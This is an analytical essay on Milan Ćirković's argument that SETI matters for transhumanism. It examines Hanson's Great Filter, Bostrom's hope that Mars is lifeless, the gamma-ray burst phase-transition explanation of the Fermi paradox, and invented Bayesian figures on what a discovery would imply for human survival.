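# Ćirković's case that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence matters for transhumanism

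## The 2003 paper and the argument it answers

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for other civilizations in space by their radio signals or other traces of their technology. It is a small part of astrobiology, the study of how life begins and where else it might exist. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome basic human limits, such as a short life or the capacity of an unaided brain. The beings that might result are called posthuman. The two subjects seem to have little to do with each other.

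The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism* (2003) that anyone who hopes for a posthuman future should care a great deal about SETI. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so he was addressing the people he wanted to persuade. He shared many of their concerns. A year earlier, in the same journal, his *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002) tried to estimate how many potential human lives are lost for each century that humanity delays settling space, and on his assumptions the number was enormous.

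Ćirković thought transhumanists and astrobiologists should be natural allies. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes or something else will eventually wipe out every species on Earth, he argued, and astrobiologists are looking for other places to live. They may also find out what older civilizations became. But he complained that some transhumanists believe intelligent life on Earth is unique, at least in the Galaxy, and so take no interest in the search. He traced this attitude to an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had taken up.

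That argument grows out of the Fermi paradox. Over lunch in 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were, and nobody has settled the question since. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) notes that the Galaxy has about 100 billion stars, many of them with planets, and that many of those planetary systems are much older than ours. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that lands on a moon or an asteroid, mines it for material to build copies of itself, and sends the copies on to other stars. By his figures, such probes could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light. At a hundredth they might need twenty million, which is still short compared with the billions of years that life took to produce us. The paradox is that aliens could have reached us long ago, yet we see no visitors, signals or alien engineering.

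### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked what the silence implies for our own future. He listed the stages on the way from dead matter to a civilization that visibly takes over space, with a warning that the list was incomplete:

1. The right star system, including organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life, such as bacteria
4. Complex single-celled life
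5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multi-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where we are now
9. A colonization explosion

Hanson used "colonization explosion" to mean expansion at close to the speed of light, first through the Galaxy and then beyond it, with changes to stars and planets that astronomers could hardly miss. He put the chance that our descendants would start one within a million years at more than one in a thousand. Life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and most of our descendants need not want to colonize space for it to happen, because the few who spread would soon outnumber those who stay.

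As far as anyone can tell, this has not happened once among the billion trillion stars in our past universe. At least one of the stages must therefore be extremely hard to reach, and Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. Yet none of the stages looks that hard individually. Biologists have plausible accounts of each step up to us, and technological optimists have one of how we get from here to the stars. Together, these accounts imply that we should see signs of engineering throughout the sky, so Hanson concluded that at least one of them is wrong.

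Let N be the number of stars, p the chance that a given star produces a civilization at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand visibly. The expected number of visible expansions is N × p × q, and since we see none, that product cannot be much more than one. Bostrom puts N at 10²² for the observable universe, so p × q has to be around 10⁻²² or less. If p is about 10⁻²², q can be as high as 1. If p is even one in a million, q cannot be much above 10⁻¹⁶, and nearly all civilizations at our stage either die out or never get far from home. The more likely stars are to produce civilizations like ours, the worse our future looks, a trade-off Ćirković calls the see-saw.

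It would help to know whether the hard part lies behind us, but the fossil record may not settle it. Hanson showed that a step that took a billion years need not have been harder than one that took a hundred million. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He will nearly always fail. In the rare hours when he succeeds, the last two locks take roughly a quarter of an hour each, although one is ten times harder than the other. A planet also stays habitable for a limited time, and we necessarily live on one where every step was completed within it. The hard steps in our past will therefore look about equally long, however hard they were.

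Hanson estimated from fossils that there were seven to nine hard biological steps. He took nine and added two more, getting the right sort of planet and getting through our present stage without destroying ourselves. He noted that eleven steps with average odds of one in a hundred, which multiply to one in 10²², would be enough to account for the filter. If the odds were equal at every step, we would have a one percent chance of getting through our present stage. They need not be equal, though, and he guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, the part he thought we understand least.

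Recent papers still use the scheme. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) repeats the choice between a filter behind us, which would make us rare and lucky, and one ahead of us, which would mean our prospects may be grim. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that the hard step may come between the last two stages on the list, where a planetary civilization would have to become a self-extending, AI-based industry in space.

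### Fossils on Mars

Bostrom came to the filter through his work on existential risks, which are threats that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) treated the silence as one of the few pieces of indirect evidence about how large those risks are. He wrote that what we know of evolution is consistent with a filter behind us, so for now we can draw only subtle hints about our chances from the silence. Finding life on another planet would make the silence stronger evidence that our chances are poor.

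In a later essay, Bostrom applies the idea to Mars. Suppose a probe found fossil bacteria there. If life started twice, independently, in one solar system, then it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy, and its origin cannot be the filter. The filter could still be a later step in our past, such as the move from simple cells to complex ones, which took some 1.8 billion years on Earth and, as far as anyone knows, happened once. Fossils of a multi-celled animal would rule out that step too. If the probe found the skeleton of something like a vertebrate, hardly any past steps would remain as candidates, and Bostrom would conclude that most of the filter is very probably still to come. He therefore hopes that probes will find only "dead rocks and lifeless sands".

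The argument depends on life having begun independently on Earth and Mars. If it began on one planet and spread to the other, Martian fossils would tell us little new, as Hanson noted.

A filter ahead of us would have to stop practically every civilization at our stage, not just threaten ours. Bostrom thought asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes were poor candidates because some civilizations would get lucky and go on to settle the universe. A more likely candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and that nearly always ruins its discoverers. His list of existential risks includes nuclear war, engineered germs and superintelligent AI with destructive goals, and he expected that there were others nobody had thought of.

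Bostrom argues that life having arisen on Earth, the one planet we have examined closely, is no evidence that life is common. The observation is subject to a selection effect, because observers can only find themselves in places that produced observers. Intelligent life might arise on a good share of suitable planets, or on one in a million billion. As long as there are enough planets for it to happen somewhere, we should expect to find that it arose on ours either way. Life could therefore still be rare, which keeps the hopeful option open. But the same reasoning has a less welcome implication, which Bostrom had pointed out in 2002, that our ancestors' survival does not show that creatures like us are hard to kill.

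The selection effect also weakens one of Ćirković's remarks. He wrote that SETI skeptics believe something probably unique in the history of science: that a wholly natural phenomenon happened only once in a vast region of space and time, though it apparently could have happened billions of times. But nobody knows whether it could have, and we can't find out from the one case we have. Ćirković also cited Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's "rare Earth" hypothesis, that bacteria are everywhere in the Galaxy but complex animals are very rare, to show that even pessimists expect life elsewhere. Hanson and Bostrom could gladly accept that hypothesis, since it puts the filter behind us.

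### Ćirković's three complaints

Ćirković called Hanson's paper important but objected that Hanson assumes most intelligent species expand, leaves out physical catastrophes, and treats hope for our own future as conflicting with hope for life elsewhere.

Ćirković gave the complaint about expansion one sentence in the 2003 paper, noting that it "does not concern us here". He returned to it five years later in *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008), where he contrasted an "empire-state", which spreads through the Galaxy, with a "city-state", which stays near its home star and gets steadily better at using what it has. He argued that the urge to spread is a product of natural selection, and that a civilization of uploaded minds or machines would no longer be subject to natural selection. Such a civilization would also be hard to see, because it would waste little energy on the stray light and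 radio waves by which we might notice it. On this view, the Great Filter stops only one unusual sort of civilization, and we need not worry about it.

Hanson had answered this argument ten years earlier. Crabgrass spreads without any purpose, he noted, and whatever reproduces most comes to dominate regardless of what the rest prefer. Bostrom compared this to a fire, which needs only one match. Ćirković therefore needs practically every civilization, and every faction within each, to have stayed home for as long as the Galaxy has been habitable. The loss of a biological motive is not enough to establish that. He mentions the more relevant idea that city-states might restrain a would-be empire among their neighbors, but he hardly develops it. His argument also fits awkwardly with his earlier work, since in 2002 he urged humanity to start settling other stars and galaxies early.

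Ćirković's complaint about catastrophes is about half right. Hanson mentions the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, a severe ice age, nearby supernovae and a runaway greenhouse effect, but he treats them as events that affect one planet at a time. He does not discuss catastrophes that set life back across much of the Galaxy at once, and Ćirković's own explanation of the silence, the phase-transition model, depends on these. Bostrom's point about lucky survivors would have much less force against catastrophes on that scale.

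Ćirković objected most to the see-saw between optimism about aliens and optimism about ourselves. He called the choice "false and a bit hypocritical" and declared that we can be optimists about life and intelligence in general. But if N × p × q cannot be much more than one, then p and q cannot both be large. To reject the choice, one has to deny one of the argument's assumptions: that at least a few civilizations would expand, that we would notice, or that they have had time. His objection therefore depends on his doubts about expansion or on his appeal to catastrophes. By 2008 he was more or less saying so himself, blaming the "misconception" on a superficial reading of the Fermi paradox and a questionable notion of evolutionary success.

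### Does anyone oppose the search?

Ćirković also wrote that Hanson's reasoning easily turns transhumanists' technological optimism into "indifference or hostility" toward SETI. A referee objected that opinions varied a good deal. Ćirković conceded this in a footnote, but added that Bostrom's "rather extreme position" was certainly very influential. He named no other transhumanist who held that position.

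Hanson does not fit the description. He wrote that we should look for extraterrestrials through signals, fossils and astronomy. He thought a radio signal would be bad news, and worse the nearer its source, but still valuable, because a species that knew its worst danger lay ahead could protect its ecosystems, take more care with risky physics experiments and build refuges. Finding nothing would be good news, and he thought that prospect should encourage the research.

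Bostrom hopes that the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing, but he doesn't object to looking, although his essay's subtitle, "Why I Hope the Search for Extraterrestrial Life Finds Nothing", sounds hostile. Near the end, he says that nothing in his argument is a reason to cancel the missions to Mars; if the planet ever harbored life, "we might as well find out about it".

That essay came out five years after Ćirković's paper. In 2003 he had only a few paragraphs of *Existential Risks* to work from, and his quotation of them makes Bostrom sound surer than he was. In the published text, Bostrom refers to "independently evolved life" and says that Great Filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" about our chances of becoming posthuman, but neither phrase appears in the quotation. Ćirković cites a 2001 version, and small differences of wording elsewhere suggest that "independently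 evolved" may have been missing from his copy.

The two sides were on good terms. Bostrom thanked both Hanson and Ćirković for comments on *Existential Risks*, and Ćirković also thanked Bostrom. The theologian Ted Peters (2016) found in *Outer space and cyber space* that astrobiologists who search for machine intelligence in space seem to borrow their assumptions from transhumanists. Ćirković, Hanson and Bostrom all want to search, but they disagree about what finding something would mean.

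### Three reasons to search, and the cost

Ćirković gives transhumanists three reasons to support SETI. The first, which he took from pioneers of the field in the 1960s and 1970s such as Frank Drake and Carl Sagan, is that searches are cheap and have side benefits. They produce astronomical data that are useful whether or not anyone is out there, let astronomers test their equipment, and interest the public in science, as Sagan's popular work did. They may also give people a sense of human unity by making them think about how vast space is and how strange other life might be.

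Ćirković spends only two paragraphs on these benefits, which may well be real. Most of them would be the same if the Galaxy were empty, and a transhumanist has no more reason to want them than anyone else does. Other kinds of astronomy also supply the data, equipment tests and public interest. The sense of unity is more specific to SETI, but he admits that it is hard to quantify and offers no evidence that several decades of searching had produced any.

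Returning to cost at the end of the paper, Ćirković says he thinks even Cyclops, an early 1970s plan for a very large array of radio telescopes, would cost almost nothing compared with developing artificial intelligence, defending the Earth against impacts or building O'Neill colonies, which are giant inhabited space stations. He gives no figures. The argument is sound, but it only answers the objection that a search would be too expensive. Even a cheap search needs a reason to justify it, though a modest one is enough.

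The other two reasons do depend on there being aliens to find, despite the silence. A discovery would show that a civilization can survive the dangerous technologies we are now acquiring. And if several civilizations are about to start settling the Galaxy, Ćirković argues, we should know who our rivals are.

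## Ćirković's explanation of the silence: a Galaxy only recently safe for complex life

If the Galaxy is otherwise empty, we'll find neither an encouraging example nor a rival. Ćirković therefore had to answer the two best-known arguments that it is empty, which he called "at best inconclusive, and at worst plain wrong". One is based on how quickly a civilization could settle the Galaxy, the other on how long evolution took to produce us. His main answer to both is that violent explosions kept complex life from developing very far anywhere in the Galaxy until recently.

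### Two arguments that we are alone

The settlement argument is the Fermi paradox. Ćirković gives the usual estimates for filling the Galaxy as 1 to 100 million years. The astrophysicist James Annis, in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999), reached 100 million years by allowing a thousand years for each move of about a light-year, so that a new colony has time to prepare its own ships. Even at that pace, settlers could have crossed the Galaxy a hundred times in its 10 billion years.

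Ćirković gave a few brief replies. William Newman and Carl Sagan had modeled settlement as slow diffusion from star to star and estimated that it would take about a billion years, so perhaps the settlers are "still on the way". Perhaps self-replicating probes destroy young civilizations instead of settling, as David Brin had suggested. Or settlers may leave pockets of the Galaxy alone for a very long time, and we may be in one of them.

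These replies do little to help his argument. A billion years is only a tenth of the Galaxy's age. Hanson had already asked why killer probes would not also settle the systems they reached, since settling would give them more probes and leave less for competitors. An untouched pocket of the Galaxy would explain why nobody is here, but not why astronomers see no engineering elsewhere.

The physicist Brandon Carter published the second argument in 1983. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain it clearly in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. In Carter's round figures, we appeared when the Earth was 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star, so it is odd that the two figures are within a factor of two.

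Carter considered how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers. If it needs far less time than the Sun's lifetime, we should have evolved much earlier. If it needs about the same time, the match is a coincidence, which Carter thought the least plausible option. If it needs far more, nearly every star dies before observers evolve, and the few who do evolve tend to appear late in their star's life. Carter chose this last option, which makes intelligent life very rare.

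Hanson's example of five locks shows why the lucky few should expect to succeed late. In the rare cases when all five locks open within the hour, an average of 0.24 hours is left, no more than each of the two hardest locks takes. Success therefore tends to come about three-quarters of the way through the hour.

If observers evolve only after n hard steps, on average about 1/(n + 1) of their planet's habitable time is left when they appear. They would appear on average halfway through that time with one hard step, and four-fifths of the way through with four. Carter settled on one or two hard steps because he thought the Earth had another 5 billion years. According to Mills and colleagues, later models predict that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, has only 1 to 1.9 billion years left. That would mean we appeared 70 to 80 percent of the way through, which fits three or four hard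 steps better.

### Bursts that reset evolution

A gamma-ray burst is a brief, very energetic explosion, which astronomers trace to colliding neutron stars or the collapse of very massive stars. Annis supposed that each burst in the Galaxy kills the land animals on all of the Galaxy's planets. Life in the sea survives, but evolution on land has to start again. As long as the time between bursts is much shorter than the time land animals need to develop intelligence, none of them develop it.

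Bursts become rarer as the Galaxy ages, because it forms fewer new stars. Eventually the average gap between them grows to about the time intelligence needs to evolve, and intelligent species appear in many places at nearly the same time. Annis thought a burst would probably not kill an advanced civilization, so species that reach that stage can spread. He compared the change to water freezing once the temperature falls low enough, which is why Ćirković calls this a phase-transition model.

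Annis estimated that intelligence takes roughly 200 million years to evolve, half for sufficiently complex land animals to appear and half for one of them to become intelligent. This is a guess based on the Earth, the only known example. Dinosaurs did not become intelligent in 200 million years, while mammals took about 70 million once the dinosaurs were gone. Birds and mammals also have about ten times the brain mass of fish or reptiles of the same weight.

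For the gap between bursts, he started from the 300 or so that astronomers detect each year. Spread over about a billion observable galaxies, that is one burst per galaxy every 3 million years on average. He assumed that the rate has fallen exponentially:

r(t) = r(0) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the beginning, and τ, the time in which the rate falls to about 37 percent of what it was, is 2.5 billion years. If the average gap over the whole period T is 3 million years, the gap today is

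3 million × (τ/T) × (e^(T/τ) − 1).

Annis took T, the age of the universe, to be 15 billion years. T/τ is then 6, e⁶ is about 403, and the present gap is about 200 million years, though he states 220 million. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years for T, the gap is about 135 million years. Either way, the gap is close to the time he thought intelligence needs.

This answers the settlement argument. Crossing the Galaxy takes about 100 or 200 million years, and other civilizations have had only that long to reach us since the last burst, not 10 billion years. It also answers Carter, who had dismissed fast evolution because he could think of no reason for our arrival to have been greatly delayed. Repeated extinctions would be such a reason. Ćirković concluded that Earths "might be rare in time, not in space".

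The answer to Carter is weaker than it looks, at least in Annis's version, because bursts that kill only land animals don't explain why animals took so long to appear in the sea. Life on Earth has been on land for only about 400 million years. Ćirković's argument requires bursts that also set back complex life in water. He cited an estimate that bursts are deadly to organisms with complex cells out to about 46,000 light-years, and he expected a later pulse of cosmic rays that would penetrate several kilometers of rock.

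Annis wrote, "Here I will explicitly assume that gamma-ray bursts are lethal." He had some grounds for this assumption. A burst at the Galaxy's center would, for a few seconds, deliver about a tenth as much energy to the Earth as sunlight does. If it destroyed half the ozone layer, the most damaging ultraviolet light at the surface would increase fiftyfold. But he left open whether a burst would destroy that much ozone, and whether life on land would then die out.

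The timing is also very sensitive to τ. If τ were 1 billion years and the other figures stayed the same, gaps would have reached 200 million years some 7 billion years ago, and the settlers would have had plenty of time. If τ were 5 billion years, the present gap would be about 16 million years, and we should not be here. A τ of 5 billion years is not far-fetched, since *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević 2009) uses it.

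Bursts also occur at irregular intervals, so a long average gap includes some short gaps and some very long ones. From Annis's figures, we would expect about three quiet stretches of at least 200 million years to have begun more than a billion years ago. Intelligent life could have appeared during any of them, on planets that already had land animals, and by now it would have had time to spread throughout the Galaxy.

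### How deadly are the bursts?

Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, looked at what a burst would have done to our ancestors. They started from a 2014 estimate by Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez, who put the chance that a dangerous burst hit the Earth in the last 500 million years at about 50 percent. A dangerous burst is one that delivers at least 100 kilojoules per square meter, enough to destroy about 91 percent of the ozone.

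The gamma rays from a burst are less dangerous than ordinary sunlight during the following decade, when there is little ozone to filter out the ultraviolet. The gamma rays usually last a minute or so at most, they strike only one side of the planet, and a few meters of water stop nearly all of them. Using maps of the continents over the past 540 million years, Sade and colleagues found that a random burst never had more than a 5.8 percent chance of hitting 90 percent of the land.

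Life did not depend on an ozone layer until about 540 million years ago, though. Our ancestors then lived in water until some 350 to 375 million years ago, and for most of the age of the dinosaurs they burrowed or came out at night. That leaves only 100 to 200 million years in which a burst could have wiped them out. Even in 200 million years, the expected number of dangerous bursts is 0.35 at our distance of about 28,000 light-years from the Galaxy's center.

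Sade and colleagues estimate that bursts can stall the evolution of intelligence on land only where they occur more often than once every 100 to 200 million years. That happens much closer to the Galaxy's center, so they conclude that bursts do little to explain the Fermi paradox.

Parts of this analysis are debatable. Creatures on another planet might not have been nocturnal at the right time, and the analysis covers gamma rays and ultraviolet but not the cosmic rays that worried Ćirković. It also uses a recent burst rate, while the phase-transition model depends on a higher rate in the past. But even if the rate has fallen as fast as Annis assumed, the average gap between bursts at our distance from the center would have passed 100 million years about 4.3 billion years ago and 200 million about 2.6 billion years ago, so the Galaxy would have been safe for too long to explain the silence.

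In *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026) added supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, quasars and close encounters between stars to a large simulation of galaxy formation, and calculated how much time planets spend habitable. They found that in a galaxy like ours, gamma-ray bursts cause about one extinction per planet every million billion years.

That figure can't be used to test Annis's model, because they count an event as an extinction only if it kills everything on the planet. Their threshold is about a million times the energy that would wreck the ozone layer, and a burst would have to go off within about 40 light-years to reach it. They deliberately left out lesser disasters. The late Ovdovician extinction, which some researchers blame on a burst, killed about 85 percent of marine species, yet biodiversity recovered in roughly 10 million years. Biodiversity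 can recover without restoring a lineage that was on its way to intelligence, but 10 million years is still far less than the 200 million years that a burst sets evolution back in Annis's model.

The most favorable recent evidence for Ćirković comes from GRB 221009A, a gamma-ray burst detected in October 2022 and the brightest ever recorded. Astronomers had estimated that a burst this bright should reach Earth only once in 10,000 years, but they have been watching for about fifty. Finke and Razzaque (2024), in *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?*, proposed that it belongs to a separate population of bursts with unusually narrow jets, in which case bursts this bright may reach Earth about every 200 years. Such a burst could cause a mass extinction from about 100,000 light-years away, roughly the width of the Galaxy.

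If they are right, a burst of this kind causes a mass extinction on the Earth, and on any other planet in the Galaxy, about once every 500 million years. Their more detailed calculation gave 520 million years, and a simpler one gave 100 million. Confirming that the population exists would require another such burst, which probably won't come for more than a century. It also isn't clear that the rate is high enough for Ćirković's explanation. If one such burst every 520 million years is added to the ordinary bursts that Sade and colleagues count, the average gap at our position falls to about 270 million years, which is still longer than the 100 to 200 million at which they think evolution would stall.

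A more serious difficulty is that a burst would not reset the whole Galaxy at once, because it sends out most of its energy in two narrow jets and harms only the planets in their path. With the two-degree jets that Barnes and colleagues assume, that is about one planet in 1,600. Annis's figure of one burst every 3 million years can still be about right for any given planet, since it comes from bursts that happened to point at us, but different planets would be hit at different times.

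Bostrom's point about lucky survivors then applies again. Nearly 6 billion years ago, on Annis's figures, the average gap between hits was 20 million years, and a given planet had about one chance in 22,000 of going 200 million years without a hit. About 45 out of a million habitable planets would have gone that long. Some of them may have had no land animals yet, but one early civilization that spread would have been enough.

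### What is left without the bursts

Besides gamma-ray bursts, Ćirković listed climate changes as stars pass through the Galaxy's spiral arms, neutrinos from collapsing stars, and Galactic tides that shake comets loose and send them toward planets. He noted that astronomers seemed to have abandoned an older suggestion, outbursts from the Galaxy's core, which would have reached everyone. In 2009 Ćirković and colleagues added clumps of dark matter and pointed out that the risks add up.

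Other dangers add to the total risk, but the model only works with one that affects most of the Galaxy together and has faded recently. Stars cross spiral arms at different times, so the resulting ice ages would not coincide. Ćirković gave the well-understood decline of gamma-ray bursts as their advantage over the other candidates. Without that decline, there is no particular reason why the Galaxy should have become safe about now.

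His case against Carter is stronger. Ćirković and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Wilson's objection that a single case not chosen at random cannot tell us how long evolution usually takes. The objection goes a little too far, because our late arrival is some evidence against fast evolution unless something caused a delay. But many things could have caused one. Ćirković and colleagues mention heavy bombardment by asteroids, which may have wiped out early life several times, and the "Snowball Earth" episodes, when ice covered nearly the whole planet.

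The astrophysicist Mario Livio had also questioned whether a star's lifetime and the pace of evolution are independent. Land life needs an ozone layer, and how quickly one forms depends on the star's ultraviolet light. Both that light and the star's lifetime depend on its mass. If lifetime and evolution are linked in this way, the near match that Carter found odd needs no special explanation.

Ćirković and colleagues also ran a simple simulation of a million habitable planets over 12 billion years. They randomly assigned each planet the time it would need to produce intelligence, from 100 million to 10 million billion years, and each burst had a probability Q of setting a planet back to the start. When Q was large, the number of inhabited planets stayed level for about a billion years at a time and then jumped, whereas a small Q made the number grow gradually.

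The simulation shows how synchronized disasters would undermine Carter's reasoning, but it doesn't show that they happened. Q is, to a first approximation, the chance that a planet lies in a burst's lethal zone, which is small if the jets are narrow. The simulation also draws evolutionary times evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a quarter of the planets a time shorter than the age of the Galaxy. Carter concluded that hardly any planets have such short times. The paper's stated aim is only to undermine his argument, not to show that extraterrestrial intelligence exists.

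Mills and colleagues have since offered a better reply that doesn't depend on explosions. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multi-celled animals and *Homo sapiens*. These came 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest interval was only two or three times the shortest. Hanson's locks would lead us to expect this kind of even spacing, and Mills and colleagues admit that it makes the hard-steps model plausible.

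But the case that these steps were improbable rests mainly on each having happened only once, whereas image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. A step that looks unique may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages later dying out. Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. On their account, complex cells, animals and humans could each appear only once the Earth's surface had become suitable for them, which took geological lengths of time. This would explain why humans arrived so late. They present the idea as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it.

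If they are right, Carter's argument is much weaker, but this helps Ćirković only to a limited extent. Intelligent life becomes more likely on planets like ours, which strengthens the settlement argument and, through the see-saw, gives us more reason to worry about our future. Such planets also would not all have become suitable at the same time. Ćirković cites Charles Lineweaver's estimate that the average Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is almost 2 billion years older than the Earth. He meant it to show that the Galaxy's history has not been uniform, but it also means that many of our potential neighbors had a long head start.

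Mills and colleagues note that most people who work on SETI are not puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) tried to estimate how likely it is that a signal would have reached us in 65 years of listening, if we could detect one from up to 500 light-years away. In their model, each planet moves at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which its inhabitants send and receive signals.

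They ran the model with 100,000 random combinations of settings. Even with habitable planets around 60 percent of stars, the median chance of contact was below 0.42. It was below 0.06 when they kept only the cases in which a planet takes about as long as the Earth did to reach its Space Age, roughly 4.5 billion years. In many of these cases, we should expect to hear nothing. Some settings make the silence puzzling, including all those in which planets reach a Space Age in under a billion years on average.

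This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a few decades without a signal prove we are alone. But a sphere of 500 light-years contains only about 2 million of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars. Civilizations in the model also stay at home and send signals, so it leaves out the possibility that one far outside that sphere began to spread long ago. Spahn and Teufl also cap the average Space Age at 10,000 years. A shorter Space Age makes the silence easier to explain, but a transhumanist would not welcome that explanation.

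## What a discovery would say about our own survival

Ćirković hoped that we could learn something from SETI about whether civilizations like ours can last. He thought it too optimistic to place the Great Filter behind us and too pessimistic to place us at its beginning. Our ancestors survived several billion years of threats, but we could still destroy ourselves with nuclear weapons, biotechnology or nanotechnology, by accident or on purpose. He also listed less certain risks, such as the abuse of AI or a physics experiment that shifts empty space into a lower-energy state and destroys everything around it.

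Such lists make some people despair. During the Cold War, a common answer to Fermi's question was that the aliens had destroyed themselves with nuclear weapons. Ćirković feared that pessimism breeds fatalism and irresponsibility, which make a disaster more likely. He wrote that the "best antidote" would be to discover an advanced civilization, or something equivalent that we might not call a society, such as a planet-sized computer. If astronomers could tell what technologies it used, we would learn which ones a civilization can survive. Even without those details, we would know that surviving the dangers is possible.

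### Good news or bad news?

Carl Sagan had made much the same case a quarter of a century earlier, in a 1978 magazine article, *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He pointed out that a society even slightly behind ours would have no radio astronomy, so anyone who sends us a message is probably far ahead of us. Even before decoding it, we would know that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence". Sagan also hoped that an early message might include advice on avoiding technological disaster.

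Hanson thought a radio signal would be bad news because it would show that the steps up to radio are easier than we had hoped. A nearby source would be worse because it would suggest there are more such civilizations. If they are spread evenly and the nearest is 100 light-years away instead of 1,000, there are about a thousand times as many. The see-saw then implies that the share that go on to expand visibly is about a thousand times smaller. This reasoning would fail if older civilizations had already filled space and were hiding from us, but Hanson found that hard to believe.

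Sagan and Hanson also drew opposite conclusions from silence. Sagan wrote that if a thorough search found nothing, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they build powerful transmitters. He believed that life starts easily and often becomes intelligent, and he put the number of technical civilizations in the Galaxy at around a million, so silence would suggest that they don't last. Hanson would be pleased to find nothing. He left open how hard the early steps are, and if they are very hard, we should expect silence. His position is safer, since nobody knows how easily intelligence evolves.

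Hanson and the pair of Sagan and Ćirković disagree less about a signal than they seem to, because they have different senders in mind. Hanson's argument applies to a civilization at about our stage, whose future is as uncertain as ours, while Sagan and Ćirković were thinking of one that has survived long past it.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Take three accounts of the silence:

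- **Rare start:** life or intelligence hardly ever arises, so the filter is behind us.
- **Late filter:** civilizations like ours are common, but nearly all of them die out.
- **Phase transition:** explosions held back complex life across the Galaxy until recently.

Each account implies some chance that we survive and makes a given discovery more or less likely. All the figures are made up for illustration.

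| | Rare start | Late filter | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our chance of lasting | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of finding independent life on Mars | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of finding a lasting civilization | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |

Bostrom's argument about Mars can be put in numbers. Suppose someone considers only a rare start and a late filter, and thinks them equally likely. Our chance of lasting is 0.5 if the start is rare and 0 if the filter is late, which averages to 0.25. Now a probe finds life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth. The new weight of each account is its old weight times the probability of the discovery under that account. This is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for the rare start and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the late filter. The rare start now has only about 0.2 percent of the total weight, so our chance of lasting falls to 0.001.

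If the phase transition gets an equal share of the initial weight, our chance starts at 0.33 and falls only to 0.25, because the phase transition explains Martian life just as well as a late filter does. A signal from a civilization at our stage would likewise count against a rare start, without showing how such civilizations end.

Discovering a lasting civilization, by contrast, raises our chance of survival from 0.33 to 0.50, or from 0.25 to 0.42 for someone who leaves out the phase transition.

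Ćirković's model therefore makes life on Mars less bad news for our survival, but still bad news. Giving the model an equal weight is also generous, because gamma-ray bursts fit it poorly. If its weight is one-tenth, with the rest divided equally between the other accounts, finding life on Mars would cut our chance of survival from about 0.28 to 0.09.

Ćirković's hope of finding a survivor doesn't depend on the model. Without the model, though, the rise to 0.42 depends on my assumption that a lasting civilization is five times as likely under a rare start as under a late filter.

 

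That ratio is open to dispute. If civilizations rarely start, there are few to find, though many of them last, whereas a late filter leaves many civilizations to find but lets hardly any last. If a discovery were equally likely under both accounts, our chance of survival would stay at 0.25. But neither account leads us to expect a lasting neighbor, so finding one would cast doubt on both. The obvious alternative is that civilizations often last but rarely spread.

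### Surviving without spreading

Ćirković wrote that success in SETI would show "that it is possible to pass the 'Great Filter'". Strictly speaking, a radio signal could not show that, because Hanson's filter ends with visible expansion into space, and the sender could be a million-year-old civilization that has never left home.

The chance q that a civilization at our stage expands visibly is the chance s that it lasts times the chance v that a lasting civilization expands. The silence means that N × p × s × v cannot be much more than one. If we learn that p and s are large, v must be tiny. For example, if the Galaxy held a million lasting civilizations and none had settled it, v could hardly be much above one in a million.

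Whether this is good news depends on what one hopes for. Hanson noted that if travel between the stars is practically impossible, we have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system at any speed. A transhumanist who wants a longer life and a better mind could accept that, but one who wants to fill the Galaxy with posthumans could not. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction.

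We would also learn little about the odds of survival from finding one surviving civilization. The discovery would refute the fatalistic claim that worried Ćirković, that every civilization destroys itself. But astronomers are more likely to notice civilizations that survived than ones that died out, and a thousand may have failed for each one that lasted. Ćirković gives no evidence that gloom makes people irresponsible or that a discovery would relieve that gloom. Hanson expected a warning to make people more careful, and reassurance could have the opposite effect.

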